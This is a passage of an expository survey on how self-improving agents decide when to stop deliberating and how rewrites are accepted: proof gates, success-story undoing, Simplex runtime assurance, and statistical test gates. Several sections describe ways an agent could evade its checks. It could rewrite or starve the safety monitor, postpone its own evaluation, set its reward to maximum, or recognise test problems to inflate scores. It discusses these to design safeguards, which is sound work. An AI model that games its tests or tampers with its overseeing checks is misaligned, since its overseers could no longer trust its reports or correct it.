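0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

Most of the improvement comes from being allowed to board the train. Taking the train without considering the taxi would succeed 80 percent of the time. The four minutes of taxi planning add five percentage points and delay nothing, because the train hasn't left yet.

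With a limit of 25 minutes, the train always arrives too late. The taxi has to be on its way within two minutes, but planning takes at least four, so a traveller who needs a complete plan before acting can't arrive on time. A traveller who immediately calls a taxi arrives on time if payment is quick, which has a probability of 0.5.

### When the first step can't be undone

A step can be irreversible in practice just because undoing it takes too long. A traveller who takes the train could ride back, but by then there would be no time for a taxi.

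The model maximises the chance of success, so it treats all failures as equally bad. That may be wrong if acting early can make things worse than doing nothing. Suppose that arriving on time is worth 1, staying at home is worth 0 and being stranded at the wrong terminal is worth −L. Leaving early strands the traveller 15 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15L. Waiting for a complete plan is worth 0.25. Leaving early is better only if L is less than 4.

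Some early actions carry little risk because they are useful under almost any plan. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that puts water on to boil before it has decided how to make dinner. In a more urgent example from the paper, a truck is backing towards a self-driving car, and the car should move out of the way before it plans its route.

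### How hard is it to choose the right moment?

Elboher and colleagues showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the agent knows every deadline, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for robots that have to finish planning before they move. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

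If the deadlines are known, at least one optimal policy is "lazy", which means it delays each action as long as it can without missing a deadline or overlapping another action. Waiting keeps other plans available and has no downside here, because the agent only has to meet each deadline. An agent that loses reward with every minute of delay would have reason to start sooner.

Elboher and colleagues found two special cases that are easier to solve, both with known deadlines. Their algorithms for these cases run in pseudo-polynomial time, which here means time polynomial in the number of time steps.

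The first case limits how many actions each partial plan already contains, so the solver can try every possible timing. With 60 time steps, there are at most 3,600 ways to time two actions, but up to 6 × 10¹⁷ ways to time ten.

In the second case, every plan has the same slack, which is how long the agent can delay its known actions and still meet the deadline. For each plan, the solver then needs to consider only the timing in which the agent starts at the last possible moment.

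For the general case, they tested faster methods that don't guarantee the best answer. They used the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 frame, and gave each puzzle a tight deadline. When a move took one unit of time, most methods usually succeeded. As moves became slower, the methods that had to finish planning before moving succeeded less and less often, while those that could move early did much better.

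One of the most successful methods fixes each partial plan's actions at their latest possible times, then divides the planning time greedily, always choosing what looks best at that moment. It took less than a second. Some simpler methods succeeded slightly less often but were orders of magnitude faster. Calculating the exact best policy was impractical with more than two partial plans, so an agent that tried would probably miss its deadline while working out when to act.

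### Planners that act while they plan

Coles and colleagues built the idea into a working planner in 2024. It starts an action early only if doing so raises its estimated chance of success by more than a set threshold and it has explored enough of what could follow. If an action looks promising but is barely explored, the planner explores it further before deciding. Starting the wrong action can make the goal unreachable, whereas a mistake in ordinary search wastes only a little computing time.

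In tests on a simulated factory with robots and delivery deadlines, acting early helped most when the computer was slow. On a fast computer, planning first could be better because it avoided committing to a poor action. With unlimited speed, the agent would lose nothing by completing its plan before acting.

In 2025, Coles, Karpas and colleagues presented a simpler planner in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*. When choosing what to explore, it alternates between favouring partial plans that seem close to the goal and favouring plans that would probably succeed if the agent had already started them. The table shows how many of 800 factory tests (100 problems at eight computer speeds) each planner solved. The first two planners have an advantage because their figures use the best settings for each speed, while the 2025 planner uses one setting throughout.

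| Robots | Complete plan first | 2024 planner | 2025 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 588 | 593 |
| 2 | 108 | 259 | 267 |
| 3 | 25 | 99 | 112 |

Acting early made little difference overall with one robot, but it more than doubled the number of solved problems with two and quadrupled it with three. Extra robots give the planner many more possibilities to search. These totals include some settings where acting early did much worse. With one robot and a computer that examined 50 possibilities per second, the 2025 planner solved 30 of the 100 problems, while planning first solved 85.

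Coles and colleagues call some early actions "poisoned chalices". These actions look attractive because the planner has barely examined what follows them, but they make the goal hard or impossible to reach. An unproved rewrite can look good for the same reason.

An agent must also decide when to pause and think, and how many steps of a partial plan to commit to at once. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml found in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* that considering both carefully reduced the total time to reach the goal in several standard test problems. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) treats commitment and thinking time as a single choice, because a robot that commits to a longer stretch of movement has longer to compute the next one. *PACE* (2026) also uses the time a robot spends carrying out an action to reason about what comes next.

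Language models face the same problem when their environment changes while they reason. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that models usually learn to reason in environments that stay the same until they act. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives the example of Tetris, in which a model can compare placements while a piece is high above the stack but has to decide faster as it falls.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tested an agent called AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with slower planning. As the tasks became harder and the time shorter, it consistently did better than agents that used only one of the two. This fits Russell and Subramanian's conclusion that an agent with limited computing power should have both quick and slow procedures.

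### From early actions to early rewrites

An agent with a proof gate can still take ordinary actions under its existing program before the proof is finished, such as boarding a train with half a plan. It must finish the proof before adopting a rewrite.

The earlier robot has fuel for 60 minutes but needs 70 to find more. Suppose a new routine has an even chance of finding fuel within 30 minutes and otherwise fails. Finding a proof that the routine is better takes 40 minutes, and the robot uses fuel at the same rate throughout. If the robot waits for the proof, it has only 20 minutes of fuel left and runs out. If it adopts the routine immediately, it survives with probability 0.5. The chances are the same as in the 25-minute airport example.

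This robot had nothing to lose because its old routine was certain to fail. But an agent whose current program works reasonably well needs some protection against a bad rewrite.

### Change first, undo later

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm offers such protection by undoing unproved changes that don't lead to faster reward. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes how the learner saves the parts of its policy that it is about to alter. The learner also records the time and its total reward at each checkpoint.

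At a later checkpoint, the algorithm calculates the average reward per step since the most recent surviving changes began. It compares this with the average since the previous surviving changes began, or since the start of the learner's life if there were none. If the newer average is higher, the changes stay. Otherwise the algorithm restores the older policy and repeats the test on the changes before that. When it finishes, the surviving changes satisfy

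R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

Here R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times when the surviving changes began.

For example, a learner earns 1 unit per step for 100 steps and then makes change A. Over the next 100 steps it earns 2 per step. At step 200, its average since A is 2, which is higher than its lifetime average of 1.5, so it keeps A.

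The learner then makes change B and earns 1.5 per step for another 100 steps. At step 300, its average since B is 1.5, which is below its average of 1.75 since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because 1.75 is still above the lifetime average of 1.5.

The test includes the time the learner spends learning and searching, because time is measured without pause. If a change makes the learner search for so long that its average reward falls, this counts against the change. The test also credits an early change for later improvements that it made possible.

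Schmidhuber and colleagues tried the algorithm on a learner that searched for programs to reach up to seven goals in a maze. The learner carried its experience from one set of goals to the next. It needed about 1.82 million steps without the algorithm and 0.87 million with it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with the algorithm and 996 without it.

In one case, the learner had become too specialised in the simplest route to the fifth goal. After too long without further reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes that had specialised it, which made the sixth goal easier to find. Another learner, which could also change how it modified itself, made about 500,000 changes during its life and kept about 200.

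### What undoing can't repair

The success-story algorithm can restore an earlier policy, but it can't undo the agent's effects on the world. Suppose the learner in the example makes change C at step 300. C earns a reward of 3 per step for 100 steps by running a motor too hard, and then the motor breaks and the reward falls to 0. A checkpoint at step 400 keeps C, because the average reward since C is 3, which is higher than the average of about 2.2 since A.

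The early gains still count in C's favour after the motor breaks, so C doesn't fail the test until step 472, after 72 steps without reward. Restoring the old policy then doesn't mend the motor.

More frequent checkpoints wouldn't have helped, because C looked good until the damage appeared. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that no way of timing the checkpoints works well in general when the delay before a reward is unknown. They let the learner influence the timing, so a change can postpone its own evaluation. In one experiment, the algorithm ran only after five nonzero rewards, so a change that ended all rewards would also have prevented the next checkpoint.

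The algorithm also evaluates changes using only one history. If the environment improves for unrelated reasons, the algorithm can keep a useless change. If rewards keep falling whatever the learner does, it can undo a change that slowed the decline.

A change to the reward signal is even worse, because a chess agent that sets its own score to the maximum would easily pass the test: its recorded reward does rise. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the success-story algorithm only measures how useful past changes have been and doesn't necessarily favour provably optimal ones. But the older method needs no proof and has worked in experiments.

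### An unproved program with a proved fallback

Runtime assurance is a way to use an unproved program while monitoring it for danger. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it. The architecture has three parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network or any other program, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
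- The baseline controller is a simpler fallback that engineers have proved safe.
- The decision module checks what the advanced controller is about to do and switches to the fallback if necessary. Engineers have to prove that this switching rule is correct too.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up, after which the advanced controller can take over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a robot controller that switches back to the better program once the robot is safe and stable, so a false alarm needn't rule that program out permanently.

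The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. A common rule is to switch when the distance to the edge of the recoverable region is no more than the furthest the system could move before the next check.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 10 metres per second, and its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the robot travels 1 metre between checks, so the module should switch to braking when the wall is 11 metres away or closer. At 10.5 metres the robot could still stop, but by the next check it would be 9.5 metres away, which is too close.

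With this design, one proof can cover many of a self-improving agent's rewrites, whereas a proof gate requires a new proof for each one. The proof assumes nothing about how the advanced controller works, so the agent can replace that controller any number of times. The designers can prove the fallback and the switching rule safe before the agent starts, when no deadline is near.

The guarantee is also much weaker than the Gödel machine's target theorem. It ensures that the system will stay within certain limits, but not that a rewrite raises expected utility. A rewrite could halve the agent's reward without triggering the fallback. The success-story test might catch that kind of loss, so the two methods could work well together.

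### What the fallback has to get right

Runtime assurance needs a safe fallback, so it can't help if every available program is dangerous. Braking works for a robot on a factory floor, but stopping the engine doesn't work for an aircraft in flight. The robot that runs out of fuel under its old routine can't use that routine as its fallback either.

The designers also need to know when the fallback will work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that this knowledge limits how good the switching rule can be. If the designers can prove only that the robot brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, its guaranteed stopping distance doubles to 20 metres. The module then has to switch 21 metres from the wall, even if the robot can brake twice as hard. The robot stays safe, but it has less space in which to use its better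 program.

Some designs do part of the proof work while the system is running. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that runtime checks can replace an advance proof of the fallback. In one case study, their system provably prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still have to finish in time, so this approach suits questions a computer can settle quickly.

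*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the fallback and the decision module to run correctly in every control cycle, and that a fault in the operating system could stop them. A self-modifying agent could cause the same failure by rewriting the decision module, using up the module's processor time or changing its sensor readings. Designers therefore have to put these parts beyond the agent's control, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite almost all of its own code.

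Finally, the decision module has to detect trouble in time. If the robot's sensors reach only 8 metres ahead, it will hit the wall even with a perfect fallback. Position and speed are fairly easy to monitor, but a change in the agent's goals may have no visible effect for months. During that time the agent could pass every check the module makes while using its new goals to choose further rewrites.

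## Can test results replace proofs?

Test results can replace a proof when the agent only needs to know whether a change improves its average performance on tasks like those in the test. Most current self-improving agents favour versions with higher scores, which lets through many useless changes. Newer systems use statistical gates to limit how often this happens. But these gates need many tests to detect a small improvement, and they provide little information about rare disasters or unfamiliar situations.

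### Agents that dropped the proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proof requirement with coding benchmarks. They argued that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool that seems certain to help a coding agent can confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

The machine starts with a single coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that directs the model's work. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The machine tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if that version can still edit code. A version that solves more than 40 percent of these and ranks among the top two gets another 140 tasks.

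The machine archives every new version that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It picks the next version to modify at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects, up from 20 percent for the original agent. The improvement partly carried over to Polyglot, a benchmark that this run hadn't used, where the score rose from 14.2 to 28.9 percent. The run took about two weeks.

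Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own test score only weakly predicted how good its best descendant would be. Their system therefore pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 4 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. A has the higher score, but the pooled pass rate is 60 percent for B and only 33 percent for A, so the system is more likely to modify B next. It also chooses one test at a time, so it can quickly drop a version that keeps failing.

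Both machines started with an agent that solved 40 percent of 60 tasks, and each ran 800 task evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. In a larger run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced an agent that solved 40.1 percent of a set of tasks that were new to it, compared with 34.8 percent for the original agent.

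The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing how good each agent's best descendant will be is enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. One assumption is that the Gödel machine's proofs use none of its budget, so the result doesn't address the problem of proof search using too many resources.

More recent systems differ in how much they let the agent change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it in the same line of work.

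In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) lets the agent change only a small add-on to a fixed model and the code around it, and each change has to pass a statistical test to be accepted. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, so the choice of model mattered more than the self-improvement.

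### Why a higher score is weak evidence

The most common rule for accepting a change, the greedy rule, is to keep it if the new version scores higher than the current one on a small set of tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes how this rule failed for an agent that writes programs. One change told the agent to consider, before finishing, whether its program would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 test problems, the new version did better on four, worse on two and equally well on 34. The greedy rule accepted the change, but the agent then did worse on problems outside the test.

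Suppose a change is useless, and the old and new versions get different results on six tests, each equally likely to favour either version. The new version will win at least four of the six 34 percent of the time. An agent that accepts changes on that basis will accept about ten out of 30 useless ones.

*PACE*, a 2026 paper on accepting changes (unrelated to the robot method of the same name), measured this problem in small language models. Another model repeatedly edited their instructions. When no large improvement was available, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72 and 100 percent of those edits did not improve results on a separate set of problems, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

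### Betting on a change

A statistical gate tests a null hypothesis, usually that the change brings no improvement. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts a change for which the null hypothesis is true. Under this definition, accepting a change with no effect is also an error.

The gate in *PACE* tests the null hypothesis by betting against it. It runs the current and new versions on the same tasks, starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction λ of the stake on the new version each time. After each task, the stake E becomes

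E × (1 + λX)

where X is 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the current version succeeds and 0 if they do equally well. E is an e-value, which means that it can't be negative and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the change is an improvement. The gate accepts the change once E reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false acceptance.

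With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, E has to reach 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the new version loses once, it needs ten wins. The programming agent's four wins and two losses would give E = 1.5⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 1.27, so this gate would not have accepted the change.

The gate can check E after every task and stop at any moment. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet makes money on average, and choosing when to stop can't change that. Suppose the gate stops as soon as E reaches 20. If E reached 20 more than 5 percent of the time, the average final stake would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance that E ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 percent, a result known as Ville's inequality. But someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every result and stops at the first success will exceed the test's stated error rate.

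The size of the bets affects how many good changes the gate accepts. Suppose a new version wins 60 percent of the tasks on which the two versions differ. With λ = 0.5, the stake tends to shrink over time, and the gate has less than an even chance of ever accepting the improvement. With λ = 0.2, the stake tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 150 differing tasks on average. Designers don't know the right λ in advance, so some gates divide the stake among several bet sizes.

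### What each gate limits

*PACE* limits the chance of a false acceptance for each change separately. If the agent tests 100 useless changes with α = 0.05, it may still accept five on average. In one experiment, the starting instructions included a harmful sentence, and the gate accepted its removal and nothing else. The greedy rule also accepted edits that didn't help, which made up 30 to 42 percent of its acceptances. When the harmful sentence was milder and removing it was worth about 18 percentage points, the gate gained 14 points.

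The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues limits the chance of even one false acceptance during the whole run to δ. It divides δ among the changes it tests, for example by giving the k-th change δ/[k(k + 1)]. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many changes the agent tests. If δ is 5 percent, the first change gets 2.5 percent and the tenth gets 0.045 percent. E must therefore reach 40 for the first change and 2,200 for the tenth.

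This makes later improvements harder to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that the gate would accept a change that improves the average score by 0.10, when each test scores 1 or −1 and at most 512 tests are allowed. The chance was 24 percent for the first change the gate tested but less than 5 percent for the tenth. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a gate of this kind will accept only a finite number of changes even if it runs forever.

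In a simulation of a program that calculates integrals, a simple rule based on eight tests wrongly accepted at least one change in 76.5 percent of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such errors in 2,000 runs, but it used about nine times as many tests. In other simulations, it avoided more errors than a gate that limited the chance of error for each change separately, but it ended with lower performance. Almost all the extra errors it avoided were acceptances of changes that had no effect. Limiting the chance of error across the whole run is therefore most useful when a single bad change could do lasting damage.

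Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful:

E[harmful changes accepted / all changes accepted]

Here E[ ] means the average over possible runs, and the ratio counts as 0 if the agent accepts no changes. A change is harmful if it lowers the agent's true average score by at least ε. The null hypothesis is that the change is harmful, and the gate bets against this hypothesis.

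An agent that has accepted many good changes can tolerate an occasional bad one, so TRUST becomes less strict after each acceptance. In a 30-round run with a 30 percent limit, the default α is 1 percent until the first acceptance, which requires E to reach 100, and 5 percent after the fourth, which requires E to reach only 20. A language model can raise or lower α according to how promising a change looks. The guarantee holds even if its estimates are poor, because the total allowance stays the same.

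The tolerance ε allows small losses to add up. If ε is 0.10, a change that lowers the score by 0.09 doesn't count as harmful, and several such changes could ruin the agent. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software in which this gradual decline is called "bio-creep".

### How well TRUST worked

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other gates on two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and a programming benchmark, APPS. They ran each benchmark with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. In each round, a language model proposed changes to the agent's reasoning rules, memory, workflow or how it selects information. The gate then tested the most promising change on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200.

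Each run lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. They used another 300 tasks only to measure the results. The starting agents were deliberately weak, which left room for large improvements. The table gives averages across the six combinations.

| Gate | What it limits | Final gain, in percentage points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving changes accepted |
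|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 23.64 | 45.59% | 51% |
| *PACE* | False acceptance of each change | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Any false acceptance in the run | 2.77 | 0% | 1% |
| TRUST | Share of accepted changes that are harmful | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST reduced the share of bad acceptances from 45.59 to 2.78 percent. Both figures also count accepted changes that left the score unchanged as bad, which is a stricter standard than the one TRUST guarantees.

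TRUST accepted far fewer of the improving changes than the greedy rule but still ended slightly ahead, because it kept almost everything it gained. The largest fall in performance during a run averaged 5 percentage points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST. But TRUST's final gain was only 1.2 points higher, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations. The deliberate weaknesses also helped the cautious gates, because repairing a serious weakness produces a large gain that is easy to detect, so an agent with only small improvements left would be a harder test.

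TRUST's guarantee depends on the assumption that reusing test tasks makes a harmful change look better by no more than a fixed amount, which Gao and colleagues set with a parameter β. Reuse can have this effect because the agent learns from its earlier mistakes, so a new change may suit tasks that will appear in the test again. With the paper's settings, a change that truly lowers the average score by 0.10 must still appear to lower it by at least 0.08 on reused tasks.

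Much depends on this assumption. If each round draws 40 of 200 tasks, about 89 percent of them will have appeared after ten rounds. Gao and colleagues don't provide a way to estimate β from data. Without a correction for reuse, 23 percent of accepted changes in one of the six combinations brought no improvement. The share was 10 percent with their chosen correction and zero with one three times as large.

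### The two-gate rule

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) deal with reused data by limiting how flexible the agent's model can become. Their rule accepts a change only if it passes two gates.

The validation gate requires the measured error rate on a separate set of data to fall by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is a limit on how far the measured error is likely to be from the true error, and τ is the smallest improvement that counts. The margin includes ε_V twice because the current version may look worse than it is while the new one looks better than it is. If both measurements are within ε_V of the truth, an accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ.

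The capacity gate limits the VC dimension of the family of models the agent can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible set of labels. Suppose an agent has 100 labelled photos and switches to a family that can match any labels for them, even random ones. A perfect score on those photos then doesn't show how well the agent will label new ones.

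Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples, whatever the data are like, only if one finite cap covers every model family it might adopt. The cap also lets ε_V apply to all permitted models at once, so the agent can reuse the validation data for any number of changes, provided the designers fix the cap and the margins before seeing those data.

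Requiring proofs doesn't remove the need to cap the agent's capacity. In the paper's model, the agent accepts a change only after proving that it will immediately increase utility. If the utility function rewards both a closer fit to existing data and greater capacity, the agent can prove that every expansion is an improvement, even as it loses the guarantee of doing well on new data. Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake, but the paper argues that unlimited growth is dangerous even without such a reward.

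In the paper's experiment, an agent with the cap reached a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that kept expanding (lower is better). This is limited evidence for a strict cap, because large neural networks often do well on new data even though they could memorise their training data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that an agent expanding its capacity hundreds of times accumulates risk that a single large model doesn't. Their guarantee covers the worst possible data, so the cap may block expansions that would have worked well in practice.

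### How long does testing take?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many tests a gate needs. Suppose the two versions' scores on a task can differ by at most 1 in either direction. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, an observed average gain of g is enough to accept the change when

n > 2 ln(1/α) / g²

For a gain of 0.05 and an error level of 1 percent, this is 2 × 4.605 / 0.0025, or about 3,700 tests. A gain of 0.01 needs 25 times as many, about 92,000. If each test takes a minute, the larger gain takes about 61 hours to confirm and the smaller one 64 days. Making the gate stricter adds far fewer tests than detecting a smaller gain does, since reducing the error level from 1 percent to 0.01 percent only doubles the number.

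These figures apply to the gain observed in the test, which may be smaller than the true gain. Wu and colleagues' formula requires about 10,700 tests for at least a 90 percent chance of accepting a change with a true gain of 0.05.

The calculation also explains why the Statistical Gödel Machine did so badly in Gao and colleagues' comparison. With only 40 tests per change, the version in the table needed an observed gain of at least 32 percentage points in the first round and 52 in the last. For a similar reason, Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements. In one case, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points across 30 paired training runs, but the statistical lower limit on the gain was far below zero.

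Hoeffding's inequality allows for very noisy scores, so betting can require far fewer tests when the two versions usually agree. Suppose they differ on 10 percent of tasks and the new version wins three quarters of those. The average gain is again 0.05, but with λ = 0.5, the stake reaches 100 after about 350 tests on average.

The time also depends on what is being tested. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of an image classifier in 70 minutes, then compared the best one with its predecessor on 25,000 randomly drawn images in 31 seconds. In its 800-evaluation run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used about 39 processor-minutes per evaluation, including the time spent writing new versions. At that rate, 3,700 evaluations would take about 2,400 processor-hours.

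Testing still has an advantage over proof search when time is short. Designers can estimate in advance how many tests they need to detect an improvement of a given size, but they usually can't tell how long a proof search will take or whether a proof exists.

### What tests can't show

A test provides evidence only about situations like those it includes. If a delivery robot completes 3,700 test trips in summer, the results don't show how it will drive on ice. Wu and colleagues note that a change in conditions requires a new argument for why the test results still apply. A proof whose axioms describe only summer roads has the same problem, but a proof can cover every case its axioms allow, including cases nobody has tried.

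Rare disasters are hard to detect even under familiar conditions. The 3,700 trips that would confirm a gain of 0.05 are too few to rule out a 1 in 100,000 risk of destroying the robot on each trip, which would take about 300,000 trips without an accident. The score may also understate the damage, because if each trip is scored from 0 to 1, destroying the robot can count no more than delivering a parcel to the wrong address. The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee is about average scores, so it doesn't limit such losses.

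A change can also raise the score by exploiting the test. For example, a coding agent could learn to recognise test problems and return the expected answers without solving them. Running more tests of the same kind would only confirm that the score had risen. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could worsen the resulting problems with each generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments, recorded every change, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

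New test problems help only if the agent can't tell them apart from ordinary work and can't alter the test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the scoring program, the test data and the record of the error allowance outside the agent's control. Even a change that passes the test can't alter these, because the results are valid only under the rules that produced them. This means the Statistical Gödel Machine can't approve changes to the part of the agent that judges later changes, where the case for requiring a proof is strongest.

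## Which rules for ending deliberation are both safe and tractable?

An agent can stop deliberating safely and with little computation if its designers set a time limit in advance and the agent keeps its old program when the time runs out. Calculating the best moment to stop is much harder and often not worth attempting. An agent with a fixed time limit misses many good changes, but it can recover some of them by accepting reversible changes if they pass tests and requiring proofs only for irreversible ones.

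### What "safe" and "tractable" mean

A stopping rule is safe if the chance that the agent adopts a harmful change stays below a preset limit whenever the search ends, whether it succeeds, runs out of time or is interrupted. A rule that stays within that limit only when the search runs for its full allotted time is not safe in this sense.

A rule is tractable if running it takes little time and computing power compared with the deliberation it controls. Running in polynomial time, a common standard for tractability in computer science, isn't enough here. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that, for a common type of planning problem, a computer can work out in polynomial time when to stop planning. But this takes appreciably longer than the planning itself, so the agent would do better to finish the plan.

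A rule that never lets an agent change its program is both safe and tractable, so a good rule must also allow enough improvements to be useful.

### Why the best stopping time is hard to find

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) studies three decisions that an agent with limited thinking time has to make.

One problem is how to divide time between several tasks when the agent knows exactly how much each step of thinking will gain. For example, a newspaper company can save money by improving its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should instead spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4 units.

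This problem is NP-complete, and the proof again uses the knapsack problem. For each item, Conitzer and Sandholm create a task whose first steps yield nothing, one step for each unit of the item's weight. Each later step yields 1 unit, up to the item's value. If the knapsack's weight limit is C and the target value is V, the agent gets C + V steps and has to gain V units. It must spend V steps gaining those units, which leaves C steps for those that yield nothing. It can therefore reach its goal only if some set of items weighs at most C and is worth at least V.

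Steps that yield nothing make it hard to find the best division of time. A fast method could find it if no step ever yielded more than the one before, but most steps in a proof search yield nothing.

Still, this problem is only mildly hard. A standard method can divide 1,000 steps among 20 candidate rewrites in about 10 million simple operations, which is trivial if each step is a minute of proof search. The greater difficulty is that an agent rarely knows how much it will gain from each step.

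The other two problems include this uncertainty. In one, the agent has to choose an action and can test only some of the options before choosing. Deciding which option to test first is NP-hard, even if each option needs at most one test and can only turn out to be good, neutral or bad.

In the other, the agent can run a limited number of tests to find out what situation it is in. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot at the edge of a gap, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but the wrong choice destroys the robot. Walking away is worth 0. Choosing the best tests is NP-hard even if each test always gives the same answer in the same situation. In general, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

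### What remains possible

These results concern the hardest cases and assume a fixed amount of thinking time. Conitzer and Sandholm left open the case in which the agent can think without a time limit but loses some utility with each step. They suggested looking for methods that are usually fast, easier special cases and good approximations, and they didn't intend their results as an argument against deciding how long to think.

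Several special cases are easy. In the break-even model, a single inequality gives the best stopping time for one proof search. Hay and colleagues can calculate the optimal policy for a choice between a familiar action and an unfamiliar one, and Elboher and colleagues can do so for some plans with known deadlines.

A problem from economics called Pandora's box shows that a gate can make stopping easier. An agent has several closed boxes and knows the probabilities of what each contains. It pays to look inside a box, and it can keep the contents of only one. If it has to open a box before taking it, a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979 is optimal. The agent gives each box an index τ that satisfies

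E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

where v is the unknown value of the contents and c is the cost of opening the box. It opens the boxes in order, starting with the highest index, and stops when the best value it has found is at least as high as every remaining index.

Suppose the boxes are two rewrites, and evaluating either one lowers the agent's return by 1. Rewrite A has a 50 percent chance of being worth 10, rewrite B has a 10 percent chance of being worth 20, and each is otherwise worth nothing. The index is 8 for A and 10 for B, so the agent evaluates B first and evaluates A only if B is worthless. Its average return is 4.6.

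An agent that may take a box without opening it can do better. It can evaluate B and, if B is worthless, adopt A without evaluating it, which yields 5.5. But *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that finding the best policy is then NP-hard in general. That paper and *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) also give polynomial-time methods that get arbitrarily close to the best result. The better of two simple policies, Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average value without opening it, achieves at least half of the best result.

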